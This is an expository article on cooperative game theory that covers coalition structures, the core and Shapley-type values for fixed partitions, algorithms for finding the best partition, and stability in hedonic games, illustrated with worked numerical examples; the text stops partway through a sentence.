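# Coalition structures beyond the grand coalition, and game models that unite cooperative and non-cooperative games

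## Two kinds of game, and the assumption that everyone joins one coalition

In game theory, a coalition is a group of players who act together, and a coalition structure is a division of all the players into coalitions, with each player in exactly one. Examples include firms divided into rival cartels and countries divided into separate customs unions. Most of cooperative game theory, the branch that studies coalitions, assumes that all the players end up in a single coalition and studies how they should share what it earns. A smaller literature drops this assumption and studies which coalitions form and how coalitions whose members cooperate internally deal with one another.

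That second problem involves both non-cooperative and cooperative games, which the field has distinguished since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it with a 1944 book. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes them by who acts. In a non-cooperative game, the actors are individuals, who can reach an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party will want to keep it when the time comes. In a cooperative game, the actors are coalitions, and their agreements are binding, meaning that the members are certain to carry them out.

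### The same situation read twice

The fullest description of a non-cooperative game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. A more compact one, the strategic form, lists only the strategies open to each player and the payoffs that follow from every combination of them. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, supplied the standard prediction for such games. A combination of strategies s is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs:

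pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s with player i's strategy replaced by any other), for every player i,

where pᵢ is player i's payoff. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such point, provided that players may also randomise among their strategies.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual illustration. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second, and higher is better.

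| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets more by confessing, whether player 2 stays silent (4 against 3) or confesses (1 against 0). The same is true for player 2. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that both confess and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they stayed silent. A promise to stay silent would not help, since neither would want to keep it.

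In Nash's cooperative reading, the players, strategies and payoffs stay the same, but the players may communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. With an umpire, the two suspects can sign a contract to stay silent and collect 6 between them. Neither will accept less than 1, because either can get that much by refusing to sign and confessing, but this still leaves open how to divide the 6.

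### What coalitions can earn

Cooperative theory usually discards the strategies and keeps only totals like these. Let N be the set of n players. A coalition S is any non-empty group of them, and the grand coalition is N itself. The characteristic function v gives each coalition one number, its worth v(S), which does not depend on what the other players do. For the two suspects, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 6.

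Serrano points out that the formulation "whatever the other players do" tacitly assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its worth. In the prisoner's dilemma this assumption causes no problem, because a lone player gets 1 whether the opponent is bent on damage or merely selfish. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives a case where the opponent's motive matters. When two firms share a market, a hostile rival could hold the other's profit down to zero, but a rival seeking its own profit would not. One firm's worth is then either zero or its ordinary profit in a two-firm market, depending on what the modeller assumes about the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that the wish to harm one's opponent was "by no means obvious" in a general game, and justified their procedure by its success in examples.

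A single number per coalition also assumes transferable utility, meaning that members can divide the worth among themselves in any way, as they can with money that everyone values alike. If both suspects stay silent and player 2 pays player 1 2 units, the payoffs are 5 and 1. Without such transfers, the game has to assign each coalition S a set V(S) of payoff lists, with one entry per member. If the suspects cannot pay each other and must settle on one cell of the table, they can choose (3, 3), (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1), but not (5, 1). Transferable utility is the special case in which V(S) contains every payoff list that sums to at most v(S).

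*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) gives a three-player example that illustrates the main definitions. Three municipalities, East, West and South, need water purification plants and may build them separately or jointly. The worth of a coalition is the amount, in millions of dollars, that its members save by building together.

| Coalition | Cost of separate plants | Cost of one joint plant | Worth (saving) |
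|---|---|---|---|
| East, West | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40 | 10 |
| East, South | 20 + 50 = 70 | 60 | 10 |
| West, South | 30 + 50 = 80 | 80 | 0 |
| All three | 20 + 30 + 50 = 100 | 80 | 20 |

A municipality alone saves nothing. The game is superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no member in common never lose in total by merging:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

East and West together with South on its own save 10 + 0, for instance, and all three save 20.

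How should they share the 20? One answer is to look for divisions that no group has reason to upset. A coalition blocks a proposed division if it can leave and make all its members better off. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. With transferable utility, a list of payoffs x belongs to the core when the payoffs add up to v(N) and

the sum of xᵢ over the members of S is at least v(S), for every coalition S.

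East and West could save 10 without South, so South can get at most 10 of the 20. Similarly, East and South could save 10 without West, so West can get at most 10. Any division that stays within these two limits and gives nobody a negative amount is in the core. East could get all 20, or nothing while South and West get 10 each, so the core doesn't narrow the possibilities much here.

Lloyd Shapley's value, from 1953, picks out a single division. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives what they add to the worth of those already present. The Shapley value is each player's average over all the orders:

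φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain player i, and |S| is the number of members. East adds nothing when it arrives first, 10 when it arrives second and 20 when it arrives last, which averages to 10. West adds 10 if East is already there and nothing otherwise. East precedes West in half of the six orders, so West's average is 5, and South's is 5 for the same reason. East would then pay 10 towards the joint plant, West 25 and South 45. This division happens to lie in the core. The Shapley value does not always do so.

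### Why the theory puts everyone in one group

Both solutions divide v(N), the worth of the grand coalition, so both assume that the grand coalition forms. The usual justification is superadditivity, which means that two groups earn at least as much merged as apart. The reasoning is that they can go on doing what they did before they merged. No partition of the players can then earn more in total than the grand coalition. Kalai acknowledges that under this assumption the discussion turns to dividing the total and leaves out which coalitions would form. Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, uses a condition called cohesiveness, under which, for any outcome of any partition, the grand coalition can achieve one that is at least as good for every player. Manea says that the standard solutions have an attractive interpretation only in games that meet this condition.

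Economists have a further reason to expect full cooperation. Ronald Coase argued that free negotiation leads to an efficient outcome, and that bargaining power affects only how much each player gets. Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements II* that players with transferable payoffs should therefore reach whatever arrangement maximises their total payoff.

The first weak point is the claim that coalitions lose nothing by merging. In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Aumann and Dreze observed that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal. Two farmers who pool their land and share the proceeds may each work less carefully, and so produce less than before despite a better division of labour. Competition law may forbid large combinations. Aumann and Dreze would include such obstacles in the characteristic function, if necessary by giving a forbidden coalition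 a worth of minus infinity. The obstacle then makes the coalition less useful as a threat as well as less worthwhile to form. The resulting game need not be superadditive, and several separate coalitions may earn more in total than a single coalition of everyone.

A superadditive game can also have an empty core. Aumann and Dreze give an example, due to Michael Maschler, in which a single player earns 0, any pair earns 8 and all three earn 9. A core division would have to give every pair at least 8. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 24 and the total at least 12, but the three players earn only 9. In general, when every pair is worth a and all three are worth b, Ray shows that the core is nonempty only if b ≥ 3a/2, a much stronger condition than superadditivity. The limiting case is majority voting, where any two of three players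 can take the whole prize and the third adds nothing.

Olga Bondareva and Shapley found the exact condition for a non-empty core with any number of players, and Manea explains it in terms of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions, and a coalition earns in proportion to the time that all its members give it. The condition is that no way of dividing this time lets the coalitions earn more than v(N) in total. In Maschler's game, each player can spend half the time with each of the other two, and the three pairs then earn 4 each, for a total of 12.

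An empty core means only that, however the 9 is divided, some coalition could do better on its own. Maschler's story suggests what would happen instead. Players 1 and 2 find themselves at lunch without player 3. They can take 4 each now, but if they invite player 3, the three will presumably settle on 3 each. They might think of offering player 3 just ½ and splitting the other 8½, but once player 3 joins, they no longer control the negotiation. So players 1 and 2 form a pair and forgo the extra 1 that all three could have earned together.

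Whether the pair forms depends, though, on how its members expect to share its worth. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013), a survey published in the *Handbook of Game Theory* in 2015, models this for games of the same shape. A randomly chosen "ringleader" picks any coalition, whose members divide a fraction k of its worth equally, and the ringleader keeps the rest. With Maschler's numbers, a ringleader who keeps everything (k = 0) prefers the coalition of all three players, which yields 9 rather than 8. A ringleader who must share everything equally (k = 1) prefers the pair, which yields 4 rather than 3. The preference switches at k = ½, where either choice gives the ringleader 6.

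The remaining weakness concerns outsiders. In a three-player example from Ray and Vohra, the players can jointly provide a public good that nobody can be excluded from. If all three cooperate, each gets 12. If one stays out while the other two continue, the outsider gets 16 and the others get 7 each. If nobody cooperates, each gets 6. Full cooperation yields the largest total, 36, but each player would prefer to be the only one who stays out. The threat to stay out is credible because the other two get 7 each if they continue and only 6 if they stop. As long as they would continue, side payments cannot hold the grand coalition together, because each player would need 16 to stay, or 48 in total. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) had already treated coalition formation in such public-goods problems as a possible source of inefficiency, even among players who have complete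 information and can write binding agreements.

The public-goods example also does not fit a characteristic function, because a player alone is worth 16 or 6 depending on whether the other two stay together, and v({1}) is a single number. Representing such games requires a partition function, in which a coalition's worth depends on how everyone else is grouped.

### Predicting the partition, and joining the two theories

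If the grand coalition need not form, many more coalition structures π are possible. Three players can form five: all together, one of three pairs with the third player alone, or everyone alone. Four players can form 15, and ten can form 115,975, although ten players have only 1,023 different coalitions. We can count the structures for n + 1 players by fixing one player, choosing which of the other n are outside that player's coalition, and partitioning those outsiders in every possible way. For four players this gives 1 + 3·1 + 3·2 + 1·5 = 15.

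One task, then, is to predict the partition and the payoffs together. The economist Eric Maskin has described this gap in cooperative theory as an open problem. Neither can be predicted first, because each depends on the other. Whether the ringleader took one partner or two depended on how the group would share, and what a player can demand depends on which other groups might form.

The other task is to find one model that contains both kinds of game. Ray and Vohra define a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while dealing non-cooperatively with everyone else, so any model built on that definition already mixes the two. Uniting them requires more. One restriction of the model should give exactly the Nash equilibria of the underlying strategic game, and another should give exactly the core, the Shapley value or another established cooperative solution.

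The prisoner's dilemma shows how a simple model can fail this test. Suppose the model fixes a partition, lets each coalition choose its members' actions jointly, and counts as solutions the choices that no coalition wants to change. If the suspects are in separate coalitions, the solution is the Nash equilibrium, where each gets 1. Putting them in one coalition, with side payments allowed, makes every possible division of the 6 a solution, including one that leaves player 1 with nothing. The core excludes that division because player 1 could get 1 by leaving. To recover the core, the model therefore also needs a rule for who may leave a coalition and what happens when they do.

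Nash proposed deriving cooperative solutions by modelling the negotiation as a larger non-cooperative game whose moves are offers and replies. Motty Perry and Philip Reny did this for the core in 1994. In their game, as Serrano and Manea describe it, any player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth at any moment, and the proposal binds once every member of that coalition has accepted. If players' strategies depend only on who is still present and which proposals are pending or agreed, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in the core. The result requires a non-empty core both in the whole game and in the game restricted to any subset of its players, so it does not apply to Maschler's three players with their 8 and 9.

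## Dividing payoffs within a given partition, and finding the best partition

Maschler's two players at lunch already knew who was in their group when they divided the 8. Aumann and Dreze studied that situation in general. They took the coalition structure π as given and required each coalition B in it to divide exactly its own worth:

the sum of xᵢ over the members of B = v(B), for every coalition B in π.

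The payoffs within each coalition of π add up to that coalition's worth, so no money passes between coalitions. If π contains only the grand coalition, this is the usual requirement that payoffs add up to v(N), so the standard theory is a special case.

### The core and the Shapley value for a fixed partition

Consider three players who each earn 1 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 5, player 3 and either of the others together earn 3, and all three together earn 5. The ordinary core of this game is empty because players 1 and 2 can get 5 as a pair and player 3 can get 1 alone, which adds up to 6, but the grand coalition earns only 5.

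In the partition {1,2}, {3}, player 3 gets 1, and players 1 and 2 have 5 to divide. Aumann and Dreze define the core for a partition by applying the usual blocking test to every coalition, including those with members from different parts of the partition. Players 1 and 3 could earn 3 together, so player 1 must get at least 2. Player 2 must get at least 2 for the same reason. Payoffs of (2.5, 2.5, 1) pass the test, but (1.5, 3.5, 1) fails because players 1 and 3 could leave and take, say, 1.9 and 1.1.

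The coalition {1,3} can block even though the partition is not up for discussion. Aumann and Dreze have in mind negotiations in which the players assume these groups will form but may still fail to agree. During the negotiations, each player can point to what other partners would offer.

Shapley had derived his value from a short list of conditions, and Aumann and Dreze adapted the list to a partition. The members of each coalition divide exactly its worth. Interchangeable members of the same coalition get the same payoff, and a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in the two games. The only rule that meets all these conditions computes the Shapley value separately inside each coalition, as if the other players did not exist. In the example, player 1 adds 1 when arriving first and 4 when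 arriving after player 2, which averages to 2.5. The Aumann–Dreze value is therefore (2.5, 2.5, 1), which happens to lie in the core for this partition.

Players may treat a partition as given because of a motive that the payoffs do not include. Aumann and Dreze needed a reason of this kind because they put legal and practical obstacles into the characteristic function. Their example is the division of the world's academics into countries. The United States could probably absorb all the professors of a small country such as Israel and pay them considerably more, but the professors stay because they prefer to live at home. In salary negotiations they may well cite foreign offers. They may also agree to leave their attachment to the country out of the discussion, since counting it would penalise those who feel it most and so have the weakest threat to leave.

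### Choosing the partition together with the payoffs

If no such motive fixes the partition, we can look for a partition π and a list of payoffs x that are stable together. The coalition structure core is the set of all pairs (π, x) where x is in the core for π.

Only a partition with the highest total worth can appear in such a pair. Suppose that x is in the core for π, and take any other partition ρ. Under x, each coalition in ρ must receive at least its worth, since it would otherwise block. Summing over these coalitions shows that the players' total payoff is at least the total worth of ρ. The total payoff equals the total worth of π, so ρ cannot be worth more than π. In the example, the five partitions compare as follows.

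| Partition | Total worth |
|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 5 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Only {1,2}, {3} can be stable.

Having the highest total is necessary but not sufficient. The exact condition uses the superadditive cover v̂, a new game in which a coalition's worth is the most its members could earn by splitting up in any way they like:

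v̂(S) = the largest value of v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ) over all partitions {S₁, …, Sₖ} of S.

In the example, the cover changes only the worth of the grand coalition, from 5 to 6. Aumann and Dreze proved that if the core for a partition is non-empty, it equals the ordinary core of v̂.

Conversely, let x be in the core of v̂, and let π be a partition with the highest total worth. Under x, each coalition in π gets at least its worth, and the payoffs add up to v̂(N), which is the total worth of π. Each coalition in π therefore gets exactly its worth, so x is in the core for π. The coalition structure core is thus non-empty exactly when the core of the superadditive cover is.

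Letting the players split up does not produce a stable outcome in Maschler's game, because the game is already superadditive and therefore equals its cover. If the pair at lunch take 4 each, player 3 can offer one of them 5 of the 8 that any pair earns and keep 3. By the Bondareva–Shapley condition, applied to the cover, a stable pair (π, x) exists exactly when the players cannot earn more by dividing their time among several coalitions than the best partition earns. Maschler's game fails this condition, but the game with a best total of 6 meets it, since its three pairs working half-time earn only (5 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5.5.

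Several partitions can tie for the highest total. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three players own parts of a transport network. Alone they earn 3, 0 and 2. Players 1 and 2 together earn 5, players 1 and 3 earn 3, players 2 and 3 earn 4, and all three earn 6. The partitions {1}, {2,3} and {1,2}, {3} both total 7. Both have the same core, which contains only the payoffs (3, 2, 2), but the Aumann–Dreze value is (3, 1, 3) for the first partition and (4, 1, 2) for the second. Béal and colleagues conclude that a game with a fixed partition is the wrong model here, since there is no reason to favour one partition over the other.

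They propose instead to share the highest total among all the players, whichever partition produces it. One of their rules takes the Shapley value of the superadditive cover, which gives (10/3, 4/3, 7/3) in the network example. They show that only this rule distributes the highest total and satisfies Roger Myerson's condition of balanced contributions, under which player i's departure would reduce player j's payoff by as much as j's departure would reduce i's. Their other rule takes the Shapley value of the original game and divides the shortfall from the highest total equally. In the network example, this adds 1/3 to each payoff in (8/3, 5/3, 5/3), giving (3, 2, 2).

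Both rules drop Aumann and Dreze's requirement that each coalition divide only its own worth among its members. In the first game, where the best total is 6, both give (7/3, 7/3, 4/3). Players 1 and 2 must therefore transfer 1/3 to player 3, with whom they do not cooperate, and would do better to keep their 5. A planner who can order transfers may want such a rule, but players who are free to refuse would not accept it.

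A rule that shares the highest total across partitions also cannot satisfy Shapley's additivity condition. Suppose two players earn 1 together and nothing apart in one game, and lose 1 together and earn nothing apart in another. They share 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, where they stay apart. When the two games are added, every coalition is worth 0, so the payoffs total 0, but additivity requires them to total 1.

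### Searching for the best partition

The best partition can matter even when nobody is threatening to leave. In another example from Béal and colleagues, three producers must supply 1, 2 and 3 units, and producing q units at one plant costs 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. One plant for all 6 units costs 19.4. If the first two producers share one plant and the third uses another, each plant makes 3 units and the total cost is 18.7. This is lower because the saving from smaller plants outweighs the extra fixed cost.

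With three players, we can find the best partition by comparing five totals. With 20, there are about 52 trillion partitions. D. Yun Yeh published a much faster method in 1986, which Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues describe in their survey *Coalition Structure Generation* (2015). It is a dynamic programme, which solves small cases first and reuses their answers in larger ones. If the best partition of a coalition has several parts, we can sort those parts into two groups. Each group must be a best partition of the players in it, because otherwise we could raise the total by replacing it with a better one. The best total f(C) for a coalition C is therefore the larger of v(C), its value if it stays whole, and the largest f(C′) + f(C″) over all ways of splitting C in two.

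Applied to the first game, the programme starts with single players and works up.

| Coalition | Worth if it stays whole | Best split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single player | 1 | none | 1 |
| {1,2} | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 |
| {1,3} | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 |
| {1,2,3} | 5 | f({1,2}) + f({3}) = 6 | 6 |

Reading the table from the bottom up gives the best partition. The grand coalition splits into {1,2} and {3}, and {1,2} stays whole. The last column is also the superadditive cover, a game whose core is nonempty exactly when a stable outcome exists.

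A coalition with s members has 2ˢ⁻¹ options to check, including staying whole. The total over all coalitions is (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 13 for three players and about 1.7 billion for 20, so the running time is of order 3ⁿ. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) points out that this is polynomial in the size of the input, because the list of worths has 2ⁿ − 1 entries. If N is the length of that list, 3ⁿ is roughly N to the power 1.6.

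Rahwan and colleagues also describe a method whose theoretical running time for n players is of order 2ⁿ. The method encodes information in numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits, and the theoretical figure leaves out the time needed to multiply them. In practice, the running time grows roughly as 6ⁿ. The method would need several months for 15 players, while a refined version of Yeh's programme takes a hundredth of a second.

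Recent exact methods mostly save work by skipping parts of the search. SEFAR, the algorithm in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026), groups partitions by the sizes of their coalitions. With four players, for instance, every partition into one pair and two single players can be reached by splitting the grand coalition into two pairs and then splitting one of the pairs, so the algorithm doesn't need to examine ways of splitting groups of three. SEFAR runs several searches in parallel, each splitting only coalitions of chosen sizes. It also discards a group of partitions when even the most valuable coalitions of the required sizes would not total more than the best partition found so far.

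With that last shortcut switched off, SEFAR took 7.9 seconds for 22 players, compared with 19.8 and 24.7 seconds for two earlier dynamic programmes. Its worst-case running time is still of order 3ⁿ, so each extra player roughly triples it. At that rate, 30 players would take about 14 hours.

On many kinds of randomly generated games, exact methods finish much sooner than the worst case suggests. ODP-IP, which combines dynamic programming with a search that discards unpromising groups of partitions, can solve some 30-player games in seconds. SEFAR matched or beat it on most of the kinds of game tested, but lost to it on one. It is hard to say which exact method is now the fastest. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024), whose team included all four of SEFAR's authors, reported an algorithm that outperformed existing ones,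 but the SEFAR experiments do not include it. The practical limit is around 30 to 40 players. At 40, the list of worths alone has about 1.1 trillion entries.

For larger groups, one option is to accept a guaranteed fraction of the best total. Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues showed in 1999 that, if no coalition has a negative worth, searching the grand coalition and every partition into two coalitions guarantees at least 1/n of the best total. These 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions include every possible coalition, so the best of them is worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition, and the optimal partition contains at most n coalitions. No smaller search can guarantee any fraction, because a coalition it missed might be worth more than everything else. Travis Service and Julie Adams later found a method that guarantees half the best total in time of order √n · 2.83ⁿ, or a fifth of it in time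 of order n · 2ⁿ.

Algorithms with these guarantees still take exponential time. Heuristic methods can handle thousands of players, but without such guarantees. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes SALDAE, which starts from several partitions at once and repeatedly splits or merges coalitions, following the most valuable partitions it finds. In small games of one randomly generated type, it found the optimum 91% of the time, against 7% and 5% for two rival heuristics. For games with hundreds of players, the optimum is unknown, so the comparison shows only which heuristic found the higher total value.

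Stronger results need assumptions about the worths. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) shows that if the worths follow a simple random model, some methods will very probably come close to the best total in polynomial time. This may not hold for games whose worths follow a different pattern.

Limiting the size of coalitions also changes the problem by making the list of worths much shorter. *An algorithm for k-set cover* (2026) gives a randomised algorithm for the related task of covering n elements with as few sets as possible from a given list, where no set has more than k members. The algorithm takes time of order 2 to the power (1 − δ)n, where δ is close to 1/k for large k. The gain over 2ⁿ thus shrinks as larger sets are allowed, which is conjectured to be unavoidable.

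### Bargaining blocs and outside options

A partition can also represent blocs that bargain as units within a single agreement that includes everyone, as parties in a parliament or unions in a wage negotiation may do. Guillermo Owen's value, from 1977, divides v(N) in this situation. The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* define it as a variant of the Shapley value. The players again arrive one at a time and receive what they add, but the average covers only the orders in which the members of each bloc arrive consecutively. With m blocs, the number of such orders is m! multiplied by the number of orders inside each bloc.

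In the notes' example, a single player earns nothing, players 1 and 2 earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. The Shapley value is (45, 40, 35). If players 1 and 2 form a bloc, the Owen value is (55, 50, 15), so the pair's combined payoff rises from 85 to 105. If player 1 forms a bloc with player 3 instead, the payoffs are (55, 20, 45). Player 1 gets 55 with either partner, and the player left out gets 20 less than under the Shapley value. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz later used such comparisons to predict which partition forms.

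The glove game makes the rules easier to compare. Player 1 has a left glove, and players 2 and 3 each have a right glove. A left-right pair is worth 1 and unmatched gloves are worth nothing, so v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = v(N) = 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Suppose the groups are {1,2} and {3}.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Aumann–Dreze value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
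| Owen value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Core for {1,2}, {3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value ignores the groups. Player 1 arrives first in a third of the orders and completes a pair in the rest, so they get 2/3. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable and split the remainder equally, so player 3 gets 1/6 even though players 1 and 2 have already matched their gloves.

The Aumann–Dreze value for players 1 and 2 depends only on what they can earn within {1,2}. Each needs the other equally, so each gets half. The value does not reflect the advantage player 1 has because player 3 could replace player 2. This result follows from the conditions on the value. The glove game is the sum of a game that pays 1 to any coalition containing players 1 and 2 and a game that pays 1 to any coalition containing players 1 and 3, minus a game that pays 1 only to all three. In the last two games, neither {1,2} nor {3} earns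 anything, so every player gets 0. The payoffs therefore come only from the first game, where players 1 and 2 are interchangeable. More generally, gains that require members of different coalitions do not affect the value.

The Owen value does count player 3 as a possible partner. If the bloc {1,2} arrives before player 3, its members get 1/2 each on average. If player 3 is already there, player 1 can complete a pair without player 2, and so gets the whole 1 whether player 1 or player 2 arrives first. Player 1's average is therefore 3/4. But the rule assumes that the grand coalition forms, which may be wrong. In the first game, whose best partition earns 6, the Owen value for {1,2}, {3} divides only 5 and gives player 3 half of what player 3 could earn alone.

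In the core for the partition, outside options count in full. Player 1 could offer player 3 a tiny amount and keep nearly all of the 1, so any positive payoff for player 2 is unstable. Aumann and Dreze describe this pressure with an auxiliary game inside each coalition B. A subgroup S of B may recruit any outsiders T, provided that it pays them what they are getting now:

v*(S) = the largest value of v(S ∪ T) − (the sum of xⱼ over T), over all groups T of players outside B.

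The whole coalition B keeps its ordinary worth, v*(B) = v(B). In the glove game v*({1}) = 1, because player 3 gets nothing. In the first game v*({1}) = 3 − 1 = 2, the minimum that player 1 needed. Suppose we start from payoffs in the core for the partition and hold the outsiders' payoffs fixed. Aumann and Dreze proved that the divisions inside B that remain in the core are then exactly those in the core of this auxiliary game.

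Interchangeable players in different coalitions must therefore get the same payoff in the core, although those in the same coalition may get different payoffs. In the first game, for example, players 1 and 2 may get 2 and 3. Aumann and Dreze imagine universities that employ at most one game theorist each, with fewer game theorists than universities, where moving people around cannot raise the total. In the core, all the game theorists earn the same salary. This salary is at most what the least productive of them adds to their own university, and at least what any university without one would gain by hiring one. Likewise, player 2 in the glove game must accept the 0 that the unmatched player 3 gets.

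The auxiliary game also shows how outside options affect the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the single division that makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It can exist even when the core is empty. For example, suppose three professors could earn 100, 120 and 140 abroad, but their country has only 300 to pay them. If each could earn the foreign salary whether or not the others also left, the nucleolus would divide the missing 60 equally and pay them 80, 100 and 120. A better foreign offer would raise a professor's salary relative to colleagues, even though nobody leaves.

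André Casajus proposed a value in 2009 that divides each coalition's own worth among its members and gives outside options less weight than the core does. Each player starts with their Shapley payoff in the whole game, and the members of each coalition then split equally the difference between the coalition's worth and the sum of their Shapley payoffs. In the glove game, players 1 and 2 start with 2/3 and 1/6, a total 1/6 below their joint worth, so each receives another 1/12. The payoffs are (3/4, 1/4, 0), the same as under the Owen value. The two values differ in the game with worths of 90, 80, 70 and 120 when players 1 and 2 form a group. The Casajus value is (47.5, 42.5, 0), which divides the 90 that the pair earns by itself, while the Owen value gives the pair 105 of the 120 that all three players earn together.

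## Stable partitions when players have preferences over groups

Aumann and Dreze's professors stayed in a small country because they preferred to live there, but the model left that preference out of the payoffs. *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980) includes such preferences by letting each player's utility depend on both what they consume and which coalition they belong to. Later work mostly drops consumption. In what the field now calls a hedonic game, there is no money to divide, and each player ranks all the coalitions they could belong to, without caring how everyone else is grouped. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists applications including research teams, coalition governments and clusters in social networks.

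A game with money becomes hedonic if a fixed rule determines how each coalition shares its worth. Suppose Maschler's three players, who earn 0 alone, 8 as a pair and 9 together, must share equally. Each then gets 4 in a pair, 3 in the grand coalition and 0 alone. So each player likes being in either pair best, then the grand coalition, then being alone.

### Who may move, and whose consent they need

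A partition is core stable if no coalition blocks it. A coalition blocks if all its members strictly prefer it to their current coalitions. They need nobody's permission to leave.

In Maschler's game with equal sharing, the partition {1,2}, {3} is core stable. Player 3 would like to pair up with player 2, but player 2 gets 4 either way, and equal sharing prevents player 3 from offering more. A stable partition can therefore earn less than the maximum, here 8 rather than 9, whereas with transferable utility it cannot.

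The other main notions consider one player moving at a time. A partition is Nash stable if no player would rather join another of its coalitions, or be alone, while everyone else stays put. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, formalised this notion for hedonic games, along with weaker ones in which other players may veto a move, but only if it would make them strictly worse off. Vetoes are common in practice. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, point out that the European Union and NATO, for instance, require unanimous consent.

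| Notion | Who may move | Who may veto the move |
|---|---|---|
| Core stability | Any group, to form a new coalition | Nobody |
| Nash stability | One player | Nobody |
| Individual stability | One player | Members of the coalition they join |
| Contractual Nash stability | One player | Members of the coalition they leave |
| Contractual individual stability | One player | Members of either coalition |

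Adding vetoes can only remove moves, so it makes stability easier to achieve. Nash stability therefore implies both individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and each of those implies contractual individual stability.

A two-player example in Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024), *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, shows that neither of the two middle notions, individual stability and contractual Nash stability, implies the other. Alice prefers to be alone, but Bob prefers to be with Alice. If they are apart, Bob wants to join Alice and she refuses. This partition is individually stable, but it is not contractually Nash stable, because Bob leaves nobody behind who could object. If they are together, Alice wants to leave and Bob objects, so the partition is contractually Nash stable but not individually stable. Neither partition is Nash stable.

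Core stability and Nash stability do not imply each other, as Maschler's game with equal sharing shows. The grand coalition is Nash stable, because a player who leaves it gets 0 instead of 3, but any pair blocks it. The partition {1,2}, {3} is core stable but not Nash stable, because player 3 would get 3 by joining the pair. It is individually stable, since players 1 and 2 would refuse player 3, whose entry would cut their payoffs from 4 to 3 each. If no player is indifferent between two coalitions, core stability implies individual stability. When a player wants to join a coalition and no member objects, the player and all the members strictly gain, so together they form a blocking coalition.

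### A cycle with no stable partition

The standard example of instability has three players. Aziz and Savani trace it to *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game*, by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez. Player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3 as a partner, player 2 prefers player 3 to player 1, and player 3 prefers player 1 to player 2. All three prefer being in any pair to being alone, and being alone to being in a group of three. None of the five possible partitions is stable.

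| Partition | A move that upsets it | Why the players agree |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | Any player leaves | Being alone is better than a group of three |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Player 1 joins player 2 | Both prefer a pair to being alone |
| {1,2}, {3} | Player 2 joins player 3 | Player 2 prefers player 3 to player 1, and player 3 was alone |
| {2,3}, {1} | Player 3 joins player 1 | Player 3 prefers player 1 to player 2, and player 1 was alone |
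| {1,3}, {2} | Player 1 joins player 2 | Player 1 prefers player 2 to player 3, and player 2 was alone |

In every row, a single player moves, and everyone in the new coalition strictly gains. So no partition is Nash stable or individually stable. The new coalition also blocks the old partition, so no partition is core stable either. If the players keep making these moves, they go from {1,2} to {2,3} to {1,3} and back to {1,2}.

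The cycle would stop if players could veto a partner's departure. In {1,2}, {3}, player 1 would object to player 2 leaving, because player 1 would end up alone. Every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition. Each permitted move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so the players can never return to an earlier partition, and since there are finitely many partitions, the moves must end. But this guarantee depends on the veto, which keeps players in groups they would like to leave.

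### Preferences that guarantee stability

Banerjee and colleagues found conditions on preferences that rule out such cycles. The best known, the top-coalition property, requires every group of players V to contain a coalition S whose members all like S at least as much as any other coalition they could form within V. The three-player cycle violates this property when V contains all three players, because each player's favourite partner would rather be with someone else.

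When the property holds, a simple procedure finds a core-stable partition:
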